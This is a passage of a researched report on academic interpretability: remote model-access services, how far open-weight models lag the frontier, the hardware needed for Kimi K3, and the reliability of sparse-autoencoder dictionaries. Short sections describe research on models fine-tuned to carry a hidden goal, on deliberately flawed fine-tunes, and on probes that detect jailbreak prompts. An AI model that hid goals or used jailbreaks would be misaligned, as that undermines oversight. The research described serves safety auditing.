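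The server hosted three models for most of the pilot. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B needed five GPUs and the 8-billion-parameter version needed two. The software could not place two models on one GPU, so GPT-2 small took the eighth, although its weights would fill less than 1% of that GPU's memory. The team had to work out each model's GPU requirement by trial and error.

Use grew from a few requests in mid-May to more than 700 on one day in late June. Most requests succeeded, but models sometimes froze, and some that were split across several GPUs crashed. Downloading activations took up to 30 minutes. Participants mostly used GPT-2 and the 8-billion-parameter model, both of which run on one ordinary GPU, and only occasionally used the 70-billion-parameter model. The pilot therefore gives stronger evidence that researchers like the convenience of remote access than that they need it to use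 large models.

About half of the survey respondents estimated that eDIF saved them 10–30% of their time, a third said 30–50%, and one person said more than 50%. Heithoff and colleagues acknowledge that few participants answered. Their percentages would fit just six respondents, which is too few to generalise from.

The team also installed the software on a supercomputing cluster at Friedrich-Alexander University, where switching from Nvidia to AMD GPUs needed only minor code changes. The cluster's rules were a bigger obstacle. It allocates machines for a limited time, but a service like NDIF has to keep its models loaded continuously. The cluster also prohibits Docker, the packaging software that NDIF relies on. Universities therefore cannot simply run such a service on their large clusters. After the pilot, the Ansbach server stayed open to selected participants, and the team began negotiating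 for newer GPUs at Heilbronn University.

### Limits of remote access

NDIF's ready models lag behind new releases, and those it marked as hot in June 2026 were almost two years old. Academic hosts can offer newer models. The National Research Platform, a computing network shared by US universities, listed a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model in its *Available Models* and was evaluating GLM-5 (744 billion) and a trillion-parameter Kimi model. But the list covers models for ordinary use and describes features such as context length and tool calls. An interpretability service also has to make every layer of a new architecture readable and editable, including when the model is split across GPUs.

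Remote access suits experiments with small results. Each activation of Llama-3.1-70B has 8,192 numbers, or about 16 kilobytes at two bytes per number. Saving one layer's activations for a billion tokens would produce about 16 terabytes. At 60 megabytes per second, the speed of the network in the Petals comparison, the download would take more than three days. A researcher who wants a steering vector can avoid this by averaging the activations on the server and downloading only the 16-kilobyte result. Someone training a sparse dictionary can't reduce the data this way and would have to train on the server. Participants in the eDIF pilot complained that the service had no built-in support for such training.

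Researchers can do small amounts of training on the service. The NNsight paper includes code for training a probe on Llama 3.1 405B and a LoRA on the 70-billion-parameter version. A LoRA is a pair of small matrices whose output is added to a layer's output, so it changes the model's behaviour without changing its weights. NDIF creates the new parameters on the server, runs the whole training loop there, and sends back only the trained result. Researchers can also compute gradients of any output with respect to an internal value. They cannot permanently change the shared model, so they have to go elsewhere to retrain all of a model's weights.

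Researchers also have to wait for their requests to run. Since January 2026, NNsight has shown whether a request is queued, running or completed, and how long it has spent at each stage (NDIF, *Releases*, 2026). To avoid wasting a turn in the queue, researchers can first check their code locally with placeholder arrays, which catches errors such as mismatched array sizes.

NDIF hosts only models whose developers have published the weights, so it gives no access to closed models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues argue that a company could adopt the same design without revealing its weights.

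### Compared with renting GPUs

A group without its own hardware can instead rent GPUs by the hour. There is little reason to use a remote service for a model the size of Llama-3.1-8B, because its 16 gigabytes of weights fit on a single GPU. In the paper's test, patching this model took about three times as long through NDIF as on a local machine.

Renting hardware costs more for larger models. Llama 3.1 405B, at two bytes per parameter, needs a machine with eight H200s or similar. At an illustrative price of $3 per GPU-hour, that machine would cost $24 an hour, or about $17,000 for a month of continuous use. Researchers also pay for the hours they spend reading results and rewriting code, unless they shut the machine down and reload 810 gigabytes of weights the next time. At the speeds the paper measured, 500 patching runs would use only about 20 minutes of NDIF's time, even on the 70-billion-parameter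 model. Sharing a model among many people makes sense because each of them would leave it idle for most of the day.

Renting also takes more engineering work, since the researcher has to split the model across GPUs and keep it running. NNsight reduces this work but doesn't remove it. Since December 2025 it has supported current versions of vLLM, a fast inference server, on several GPUs. It runs on a laptop, a rented machine and NDIF, so a student can write and debug a patching experiment on GPT-2 at no cost, then run it on a 70-billion-parameter model through NDIF, and rent GPUs only if the project needs terabytes of activations or a model that NDIF doesn't host.

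## Can academics look inside open-weight models near the frontier?

The strongest open-weight models are newer and much larger than the ones NDIF keeps ready. As of December 2026, the strongest is Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI published on 4 November. Whether the release helps academics depends on how nearly the model matches the best closed models and on what the hardware costs.

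### How far behind they are

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open-weight models lag behind closed ones. He took an open-weight model's score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale, and found the first publicly available closed model to reach it. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears, so by 3 December it was 93 days. Claude Fable 5.2, the best closed model at that point, scored 368.

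Earlier releases show no steady trend. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind the frontier when it came out, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 and Kimi K3 was 95. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind on its release in December 2026.

Other tests rank the same model differently. When K3.1 Pro first became available as a paid service in October, it scored 55 on a second index from Artificial Analysis. That put it behind only Claude Opus 5.5 (58) and ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon (all 53), according to Willison (2026) in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Agent Arena estimates how well models do from signs in real users' sessions, such as praise, complaints and failed commands. It ranked K3.1 Pro 13th overall, according to 问舟 (2026) in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*.

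The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index. On that index, the best open-weight models of early 2026 trailed closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points. Epoch AI compares this to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The gap is wider in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. The UK's AI Security Institute tested two slightly older open-weight models and put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*).

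Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses task length to measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones. The evaluation group METR estimates each model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Mozilla fitted growth trends to METR's data in September and found open-weight models about 4.4 months behind. Closed models' horizons were doubling every 5.5 months in this fit, so the best closed model could handle tasks about $2^{4.4/5.5} = 1.74$ times as long as the best open-weight model could. Mozilla describes its calculation as a simplified reproduction of METR's.

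Public benchmarks may understate how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier. An earlier analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, found a lag of four to six months on nine benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months on eight with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, and the difference suggests that this raises the scores of open-weight models more than those of closed models.

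All these estimates compare released models. The leading closed laboratories also have stronger unreleased models, and Raschka notes that they may have reached a given score privately before any public model did. The real lag is therefore longer, by an amount outsiders cannot measure. Even so, most of these estimates are shorter than the nine months Google DeepMind took to publish dictionaries for Gemma 3. Hardware and tools hold academics back more than the age of the models does.

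### Fitting a trillion-parameter model into memory

The model card in Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* lists 2.8 trillion parameters, most of them stored in four bits, or half a byte:

$$2.8 \times 10^{12} \times 0.5\ \text{bytes} = 1.4\ \text{terabytes}$$

The actual files are slightly larger, at about 1.56 terabytes, because Moonshot left the attention matrices and some other parts at higher precision, according to SemiAnalysis. Four-bit weights are often a compressed copy of a more precise model, but Moonshot trained K3 with them from the fine-tuning stage onwards, so researchers who use them are studying the model in its intended form. The hardware reports so far concern K3, released in July 2026, which Moonshot trained further to make K3.1 Pro. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* gives the same number of parameters for the newer model.

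The table compares K3's weights with the hardware behind some of the academic work described earlier.

| Hardware | GPU memory | Share of K3's 1,560 GB |
|---|---|---|
| One A100, enough to train a Llama Scope dictionary | 80 GB | 5% |
| Four H100s, used for NNsight's speed tests | 320 GB | 21% |
| Eight A6000s, the eDIF server in Ansbach | 384 GB | 25% |
| Eight H200s, NDIF's largest machine | 1,128 GB | 72% |
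| Sixteen H200s | 2,256 GB | 145% |

None of the academic machines in the table can hold the model. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the team behind the inference server vLLM, reports that even with newer GPUs, K3 barely fits in one Nvidia DGX B300, a machine with eight B300 GPUs, and needs at least 16 of the older B200s. Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators for companies serving the model, but a researcher who runs a few prompts at a time needs far fewer.

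One user reported on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page that they had run K3 on 16 H200s in two machines, using the inference server SGLang. The weights took about 103 gigabytes on each GPU and loaded in 11 minutes, and the first token of a reply to a short prompt arrived in about half a second. The vLLM version available in July failed on the same machines, apparently because it copied a large part of the model onto every GPU instead of dividing it among them. This is a problem for interpretability researchers because interp-engine and other recent tools for reading activations run on vLLM.

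A university group without 16 H200s could rent them. At the illustrative price of $3 per GPU-hour used earlier, they would cost $48 an hour, or about $35,000 for a month of continuous use.

Smaller models need less hardware but are less capable. Mozilla found in September that the best model that runs on one server scored ten points below the overall leader on the Artificial Analysis index, and the best one for a single GPU scored 23 points below. Amazon Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters, which would take 550 gigabytes at four bits each and fit on one eight-H200 machine. This would halve the hardware, but the researcher would be studying a model about six months behind the closed frontier instead of three.

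### Goodfire's harvest from Kimi K2 Thinking

Kimi K2 Thinking is an earlier Moonshot model with about a trillion parameters. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes how the company collected enough of the model's activations to train an SAE. As a first pass, the team wanted activations from one layer for 3 billion tokens. Goodfire says a simple approach would process 100 tokens a second and take almost a year, so the team modified its own copy of SGLang.

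SGLang joins tokens from unrelated requests into one long array and cuts long documents into chunks, so activations aren't labeled with the document they came from. The model is also split across eight GPUs, each of which holds only part of the result during much of the computation.

Goodfire avoided some of these difficulties by choosing what to collect. It ran the model only on existing text, because a model can process all the tokens of an existing text together but has to generate new ones one at a time. It also read the residual stream just after the MLP's output is added, where the GPUs have already combined their partial results, so the team did not need code to reassemble the vectors.

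The modified server saves the activations without pausing the model. It copies each batch to a reserved area of GPU memory, and a separate thread moves that copy to the computer's main memory. Another thread sorts the activations by document and position, compresses them and writes them to disk.

This pipeline processed 14,000 tokens a second on one machine with eight GPUs:

$$\frac{3 \times 10^{9}\ \text{tokens}}{14{,}000\ \text{tokens per second}} \approx 214{,}000\ \text{seconds} \approx 60\ \text{hours}$$

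The job takes 60 machine-hours, or about 480 GPU-hours, which would cost roughly $1,400 at $3 per GPU-hour. Ten machines can finish it in six hours. The compressed activations took up about 33 terabytes, or 11 kilobytes per token, so at full speed the disks had to write about 1.5 gigabytes per second.

The 480 GPU-hours cover saving activations from one layer. Saving more layers in the same run would add little computing time, but storage would grow in proportion to the number of layers. At the same size per activation, all 93 layers of K3 would need about 3 petabytes for 3 billion tokens. K3 also needs two machines' worth of H200s, so each hour of running it costs twice as much.

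The figure also excludes training the SAE. At the speed Google DeepMind reported for its 131,072-latent dictionaries, training on 3 billion activations would take about nine hours on eight TPU chips, and longer if the vectors are bigger. Goodfire does not say how long its engineers spent modifying SGLang, and that work could well be the largest cost for a university group.

Goodfire trained the SAE and used its latents to steer the model, turning them up or down while the model reasoned. The company considers this notable because prompting generally changes a model's answer more than its reasoning. It gives examples but no success rates. Without a published SAE, outside researchers would have to collect the activations again to check the result.

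### What mixture-of-experts design changes

Kimi K3 is a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model. In 92 of its 93 layers, 896 parallel blocks (experts) replace a single MLP. For each token, a small network called the router scores the experts and picks 16, and two further experts run on every token. K3 therefore uses only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token. All the experts must still be in memory, since the next token may need different ones.

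If $u_j$ is the output of expert $j$, $g_j$ the weight the router gives it, and $\mathcal{A}$ the set of chosen experts, the layer's output is, leaving out the shared experts,

$$y = \sum_{j \in \mathcal{A}} g_j\, u_j$$

Patching experiments have to account for the router. When a researcher replaces an activation, the router in a later layer may choose different experts, so the model's answer can change either because the experts received different information or because different experts ran.

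The mixture-of-experts (MoE) design may also make models easier to interpret. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) compared MoE models with dense ones, which use all their parameters on every token. The study trained probes for 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and types of code, and limited each probe to a few neurons. If a probe works with only one neuron, that neuron is more or less dedicated to the concept. Probes on experts did better than probes on dense MLPs, and the difference was largest with one neuron. OLMoE, which uses about 1 billion parameters per token, beat a dense model from the same family that uses 7 billion.

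Neurons were also cleaner in models that used a smaller share of their experts. Mixtral, which picks two of eight, scored lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which picks eight of 128, or about 6%. K3 picks under 2%, so its neurons should be cleaner still if the trend continues. But the method favours MoE models, because the team kept the best result for each concept across all layers and experts. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 6,144 experts, while a dense model has one MLP per layer, so an MoE model has many more chances of a high score.

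Herbst and colleagues then had a language model describe what each expert does, and concluded that experts specialise in narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, the typesetting language. Describing experts requires no dictionary. K3 has over 82,000 experts, far fewer than the number of latents in a typical dictionary suite.

Work with dictionaries supports part of this picture. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, trained SAEs with about a million latents each on the outputs of three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. Because the layer's output is a sum over experts, so is each latent's pre-activation:

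$$w_i \cdot y + b_i = \sum_{j \in \mathcal{A}} g_j\,(w_i \cdot u_j) + b_i$$

Here $w_i$ is the encoder row for latent $i$ and $b_i$ its bias. Each term in the sum is one expert's exact contribution. At layer 30, the largest routing weight averaged 23% of the total, but the expert that contributed most to a latent supplied 51% of its activation. In all three layers, more than half of the latents had exactly one expert that supplied at least a fifth of their activation, and at least 85% had one or two. One expert mainly activated latents about Java, another latents about web pages, and a third latents about geography and weather.

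Experts are less sharply specialised by whole subject. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, looked for the neurons that contribute most on text from areas such as mathematics, medicine and code in six MoE models. Two samples shared 58–74% of their top neurons if they came from the same area and 15–24% if they came from different areas. Experts with an unusually high share of one area's neurons made up 13–23% of all experts and held 66–83% of the neurons specific to that area. But these experts also held neurons for other areas, so knowing which experts ran does not reliably show what kind of work the model was doing.

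This limits what researchers can learn from routing alone, although routing takes little storage to record. K3's 16 chosen experts and their weights take about 64 bytes per token per layer, against about 14 kilobytes for a residual stream vector. A routing record for a billion tokens at every layer would take about 6 terabytes, less than half the space needed for the residual stream at a single layer. Researchers could use the record to decide where to look, but the findings of Zhuo and of Zhou and their colleagues suggest following up by measuring what the experts write.

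All of these experiments used models much smaller than K3. The largest that Zhuo and Zhou and their colleagues studied have 30 to 35 billion parameters, and nobody has yet shown that the results hold for a model 80 times larger.

### Kimi K3 has no ordinary residual stream

K3 also departs from the standard transformer in ways that existing interpretability methods do not expect. In an ordinary model, each layer reads the sum of everything earlier layers have written. K3 instead saves the state of the stream after each block of layers. Each attention or MLP part then reads a mixture of up to eight saved states and the current one:

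$$\text{input}_s = \sum_b w_{s,b}\, r_b, \qquad \sum_b w_{s,b} = 1$$

Here $r_b$ is a saved state and $w_{s,b}$ is the share that part $s$ gives it. The model recomputes these shares for every token. vLLM describes the scheme as attention across depth instead of across tokens.

The final vector is no longer simply the sum of the embedding and every component's contribution, because the same contribution can reach two later layers at different strengths. For a given text, researchers could record the shares and treat them as fixed, as Ameisen and colleagues did with attention proportions. They could then trace what each part contributed, but not what determined the shares. Anyone training a dictionary would also have to decide whether to train it on the saved states or the mixtures.

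K3 also handles attention differently. In 69 of its 93 layers, it compresses earlier tokens into a fixed-size state instead of scoring each one, which keeps the computation manageable for very long texts. Those layers therefore have no list of attention proportions to inspect. Developers can adapt tools to new designs, and Lin says interp-engine already has standard access points for models with several residual streams. But each new design requires work before researchers can reuse methods they developed on Llama or Gemma.

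### Working without a dictionary

The largest models with published dictionaries for every layer have 27 to 35 billion parameters and come mainly from the Gemma and Qwen families. Above that size, Goodfire's releases cover one layer of Llama 3.3 70B and one layer of DeepSeek-R1.

K3's total size makes a dictionary for it seem harder to build than it would be. K3 has about 100 times as many parameters as Gemma 3 27B but uses only about four times as many per token, and the size of a dictionary depends on the length of the activation vector and the number of latents. K3's vectors have 7,168 numbers, so an SAE with 131,072 latents for one layer would take about 3.8 gigabytes, less than twice as much as the equivalent for Llama-3.1-8B. A stronger model probably represents more concepts, though, and so needs more latents. A cross-layer transcoder is out of reach, because one covering all 93 layers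 with the same number of latents per layer would have about 4.2 trillion weights, 1.5 times as many as K3 itself.

The four basic operations need no dictionary, and most are cheap once the model is running. Zhang and McCoy's patching experiment with the linguist and the actor covered every layer and 14 token positions. Repeating it on K3 would take 1,302 runs, or about 11 minutes and $9 of rented GPU time at half a second per run. For a probe, saving activations at all 93 layers for 5,000 examples, as many as Herbst and colleagues gathered for each concept, takes less than 7 gigabytes. A steering vector needs only a modest set of contrasting examples.

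Researchers can also use the logit lens, which multiplies an intermediate activation by the matrix that normally produces the model's final word scores. This gives a rough guess at what the model would output if it stopped at that layer, and it requires no training. Jacobian Lens, the Anthropic method that Lin ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, also lets researchers examine a large model's activations without training an SAE on them.

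Some of these experiments need redesigning because K3 always reasons before it answers in chat. The first token after a question begins its reasoning, so patching there does not directly affect the answer. A researcher could have the model continue plain text outside its chat format, or save a complete piece of reasoning and patch at a point inside it. The second option is closer to how people use the model, but the effect of one change may spread through thousands of later tokens.

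Researchers can use probing and patching to test whether K3 represents a particular property, but they are unlikely to discover a concept nobody thought to test for. Finding such concepts is the main reason to train a dictionary. Tracing a concept back to the training text it came from is even harder. Mozilla checked 16 notable open-weight releases and found that none included the training data information that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source requires.

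## How reliable is what released dictionaries show?

A dictionary can reveal concepts that nobody thought to test for, but only if its latents correspond to something the model uses. Since a real model's concepts are unknown, researchers look for faults in individual latents and check whether dictionaries outperform methods that take less compute on tasks with a measurable answer. Dictionaries have lost most of those comparisons. The best argument for using them is in exploratory work, where the researcher does not yet know what to look for.

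### Faults in the latents

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, searched Gemma Scope for latents that track a word's first letter. One dictionary for Gemma 2 2B had separate latents for capital and lower-case L. Dividing one concept among several latents in this way is called feature splitting. It does little harm here because both latents are easy to recognise.

Absorption, in which a general latent stops responding to a case that has its own latent, is harder to notice. Another dictionary for the same model has a latent that seems to mean "starts with S". It activates on most such words but not on "short", which has a separate latent. The "short" latent contains about a fifth as much of the starts-with-S direction as the main latent, but it activates about five times as strongly and so supplies a similar amount. Switching off the "short" latent had a large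 effect on the model's ability to name the word's first letter, but no significant effect once the starts-with-S part had been removed.

The team found absorption in every language-model SAE it tested, including hundreds of released ones. A researcher who used one latent to detect deception would not know which cases it missed.

Some concepts have no latent. In the earlier children's-story example, the name Lily had its own latent only in the larger dictionary. Widening a dictionary does not guarantee a latent for every rare concept. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations of 100 numbers from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time, and trained dictionaries with exactly 3,200 latents on them.

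When some directions were much more common than others, as in real text, TopK recovered 43% of the directions, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka dictionaries recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them common ones. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, so the reconstruction score did not reflect this difference. The test is more crowded than a real model, with 20 active directions in 100 dimensions, whereas a Llama Scope dictionary uses about 50 active latents for 4,096 dimensions.

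Every dictionary also leaves part of each activation unexplained, and that part can matter. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect harmful requests, some on the activations of Gemma 2 9B's chat version and others on a dictionary's reconstructions of those activations. The probes trained on reconstructions did significantly worse on unfamiliar kinds of prompt, which suggests that the dictionary had discarded information about harmful intent.

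Finally, training starts from random weights, and a different start gives different latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the random seed between training runs on an MLP in Llama 3 8B. The resulting dictionaries of 131,000 latents shared only 30% of their latents. TopK dictionaries depended more on the seed than ReLU ones.

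*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports a milder result from 96 dictionaries of 16,384 latents each for one layer of GPT-2. Two latents counted as the same if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means identical. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs.

Most latents reappeared in nearly every run or in almost none. The unstable ones mostly respond to word fragments, punctuation and capital letters, and they contribute little. The team switched off four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, because unstable latents activate less often, and this still harmed reconstruction much less than switching off the stable ones. Together, the unstable latents cover much the same region of activation space in every run, so they are not pure noise, but each run divides that region differently.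 A finding that depends on one latent therefore needs checking against a second dictionary.

### Dictionaries against ordinary probes

Smith and colleagues, several of whom had built Gemma Scope, published negative results in March 2025. An SAE computes its latents from the activation, so the latents cannot contain information that the activation lacks. The team hoped that a probe limited to a few clean latents would not rely on incidental cues in the training data, and so would work better on unfamiliar prompts.

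The team trained probes on 4,046 harmful and harmless prompts, some of which contained jailbreaks, wordings meant to trick a model into complying. The 3,850 unfamiliar test prompts came from other datasets and used other jailbreaks. An ordinary probe on the residual stream was almost perfect on both sets, but the best single latent could not fit even the training data. A probe on about 20 latents did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, though the team had predicted the opposite. Training the dictionaries further on chat data, as Google DeepMind later did for Gemma Scope 2, closed only about half the gap.

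This was one task, but Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, reached a similar conclusion on 113 datasets. Each dataset covers a yes-or-no question, such as whether a headline ran on the front page. They trained five kinds of ordinary classifier on Gemma 2 9B's activations, and trained the SAE probes on the 16 or 128 Gemma Scope latents whose average activation differed most between the yes and no examples.

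It then imitated a researcher who tries every method, keeps whichever does best on validation data, and only afterwards runs it on the test data. Adding SAE probes to the researcher's options slightly lowered the average test score. SAE probes gave no meaningful improvement when examples were scarce or one answer was rare. When the training data contained deliberately wrong labels, an SAE probe did no better on average than logistic regression, a standard simple classifier. The core results also held for Llama Scope.

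The description of a latent can be misleading. One latent, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet described as "mentions of living rooms", detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with a score of 0.99, where guessing gets 0.5. On French translations of these sentences, its score fell to 0.64 because the latent does not respond to the French phrase.

The choice of baseline mattered too. When probes read only the last token, SAE probes won on 2.2% of datasets. Taking each latent's highest value across the whole text raised their win rate to 19.6%, but it fell to 8.7% when the team also gave the ordinary probes a good way to use the whole text. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* reports that the team's early gains for SAEs repeatedly disappeared when it tried hard to find a strong baseline.

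Steering results are similar. In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) found that even simple baselines outperform SAEs. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a test in which the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B was steered towards a chosen language. A vector built from plain activations scored 84.5 and one built from SAE latents scored 42.3, on a measure that combines use of the right language with relevance of the answer. The two vectors acted at different layers, so the dictionary may not account for the whole difference.

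### Dictionaries against random ones

Korznikov and colleagues tested whether the usual quality scores can distinguish a trained dictionary from a largely random one. They trained dictionaries of 73,728 latents on Gemma 2 2B and restricted what some of them could learn. One version froze the latents' directions at their random starting values. Another froze the encoder instead, which fixes in advance what each latent responds to. The mildest version let the directions change during training but kept their cosine similarity with their starting values at 0.8 or higher.

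| Measure | Fully trained | Handicapped |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability, scored by a language model | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept with one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The mildest restriction leaves training more freedom than it seems to, because a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting value can still get 36% of its squared length from training. With fully random directions or a fully random encoder, the explained variance fell to about 0.6 and the editing score to between 0.57 and 0.63. Concept detection scores barely differed between the versions, probably because some of the tens of thousands of latents will match any given concept by chance.

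Trained dictionaries are better than fully random ones, but a high interpretability score is weak evidence that the latents are the model's own concepts. Gerasimov and colleagues cite a related study in which dictionaries trained on a transformer with random weights, which had learned nothing, still produced latents with plausible descriptions.

Successful edits can also mislead. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers patched a direction made of two parts. One part tracked the concept but had no effect on the output, while the other could change the output but was normally inactive. Patching passed the signal from the first part to the second, so the model's answer changed through a route it never used on its own.

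Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore recommend different evidence for different claims. A latent's description should predict its activity on new texts, including texts that almost fit the description. Researchers should compare a detector with an ordinary probe trained on the same labels. To support a claim about mechanism, they should make edits that leave the reconstruction error in place, so that damage from a poor reconstruction isn't mistaken for an effect of the edit.

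### Where dictionaries help

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, objected that the probing experiments are a poor test of dictionaries. He argued that even a perfect dictionary might not produce better probes, because depending on only a few concepts does not necessarily make a classifier work better. Neel Nanda, who worked on both probing studies, replied that people care about detecting harmful intent, and that such a large gap suggests the dictionaries had not found the right concept. He also pointed to failures on other tasks.

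Both of them see a use for dictionaries when no labels exist. Marks's example is a classifier that predicts people's professions from short biographies and relies partly on gender. If the available data never separate gender from profession, a researcher cannot train a probe for gender alone. With a dictionary, the researcher can read the descriptions of the latents that the classifier uses and switch off those about gender. But deleting gendered words from the text also worked well, so Marks accepts that the task was easier than expected.

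*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, credits SAEs with several discoveries, including that models represent whether they know facts about a person or thing and that they sometimes plan ahead without saying so. The team recommends SAEs for finding things without labeled data, and building a dataset instead once a researcher has something definite to study.

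SAEs have also helped in auditing exercises. In one by Marks and colleagues, a group fine-tuned a model to have a hidden goal, and other researchers tried to find it. SAEs could extract the goal, but searching the training data by meaning also worked well. Most developers of open-weight models do not publish their training data, so a dictionary may be more valuable to outside researchers, who often cannot run that search.

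Dictionaries can also expose errors in data. Kantamneni and colleagues noticed that a latent for ungrammatical text was active on many sentences that a well-known grammar dataset marks as grammatical. A panel of three language models classified 25% of the labels they checked as wrong. On the mislabelled sentences, the latent predicted the correct label considerably more often than logistic regression trained on the same faulty labels. Logistic regression could also reveal the errors, but the latent made them easy to notice.

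### Reading a fine-tune without a dictionary

Researchers also often use dictionaries, usually crosscoders, to compare models. A much simpler method works for narrow fine-tuning, which trains a model on one kind of material. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 narrowly fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Some had learned false facts about baking, some gave risky financial advice, and one had come to prefer cats from training on lists of numbers.

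They ran each model and its original on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text, which had nothing to do with the fine-tuning. At the middle layer, for each of the first five tokens $j$, they averaged the difference between the two residual streams:

$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(h^{\text{tuned}}_{j,n} - h^{\text{original}}_{j,n}\right)$$

Here $n$ numbers the text samples and $N$ is 10,000. The team turned the average into a list of related words, using a method similar to the logit lens, and also used the average to steer the fine-tuned model. Between 20% and 80% of the top 20 words were relevant to the fine-tuning. When the team steered the cat model and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about "cozy cat coffee".

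The team then gave these results to a GPT-5 agent, which had to work out the purpose of each model's training. With five questions to the models, the agent identified the broad aim for 91% of them. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with 50 questions. On the details, the first agent scored at least 4 out of 5 for 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the chat-only agent.

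The researchers think these traces are a form of overfitting. All the training texts share a theme, so a model can lower its loss by representing that theme all the time. Mixing in an equal amount of unrelated text removed most of the trace, and broad training of the kind that produces chat assistants left little or none. The method is therefore useful for checking narrow fine-tunes, or the deliberately flawed models that safety researchers build, but it will not explain what chat training changed. Crosscoders are more promising for studying those changes, and Minder has used an improved version to do so.

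### Which questions need a dictionary

A university group can answer many interpretability questions with activations alone. The table sets out the main cases.

| Research question | Method | Dictionary needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model represent a property for which labelled examples exist? | Probe | No |
| Does the model use that information at a given layer and token? | Activation patching | No |
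| Can a known behaviour be strengthened or weakened? | Steering vector from contrasting examples | No |
| What was a narrow fine-tune for? | Average activation difference | No |
| What did broad chat training change? | Crosscoder | Probably |
| Which unexpected concepts are active on this text? | SAE | Usually |
| How do concepts in one layer produce those in the next? | Transcoders | Yes, to describe the steps as latents |
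| Can an unwanted cue be removed when no data isolate it? | SAE, with a person choosing the latents | Usually |

Downloaded weights or a remote service such as NDIF is enough for the first four questions. The fine-tuning comparison also needs access to the original model. The lack of a dictionary for Kimi K3 therefore rules out less research than the lack of affordable hardware.

For the other questions, it is better to use models that already have good dictionaries, mainly Gemma 3, the Qwen models and Llama-3.1-8B. Training a new dictionary makes sense when a group will use it for many questions. Lamsiyah and colleagues advise trying a well-tuned probe or a direct steering vector before training a dictionary, and considering neurons or attention heads when the question is about a specific computation.

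Researchers can usually test an idea suggested by a dictionary without using the dictionary itself. For example, if a latent seems to track whether the model recognises a person's name, a researcher can collect names the model recognises and names it does not, train a probe on the raw activations, and patch between the two groups. If the effect still appears, it does not depend on the latent's description, the dictionary's reconstruction error or its random seed.

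## Who decides which models and tools academics can study?

The models with good published dictionaries come mainly from Google, Alibaba and Meta. Critics worry that academic interpretability follows what such companies choose to release. Whether they are right depends on whether a developer publishes a model's weights, whether anyone publishes dictionaries for it, and what the licences allow. A company can be open in one of these respects and restrictive in another.

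### Publishing the weights

Academics have no formal say in whether a company publishes weights. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) gives an unusually open account of how one developer decides. Before releasing two models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, the company ran its own safety tests, gave four outside organisations early access to Inkling, and fine-tuned the models to bring out their worst behaviour. It concluded that the weights were unlikely to add material risk beyond what existing open-weight models pose.

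A model that trails other open-weight models passes such a test fairly easily, but a model that is ahead of all of them is harder for its developer to justify. For riskier models, the company suggests intermediate stages such as monitored API access and hosted fine-tuning, neither of which ordinarily lets researchers read activations.

Thinking Machines is cautious about releasing weights because it cannot take them back. The same permanence protects academics, who keep the weights they have downloaded even if a developer changes its mind. They do not get the developer's next model, though, as happened to users of Meta's Llama.

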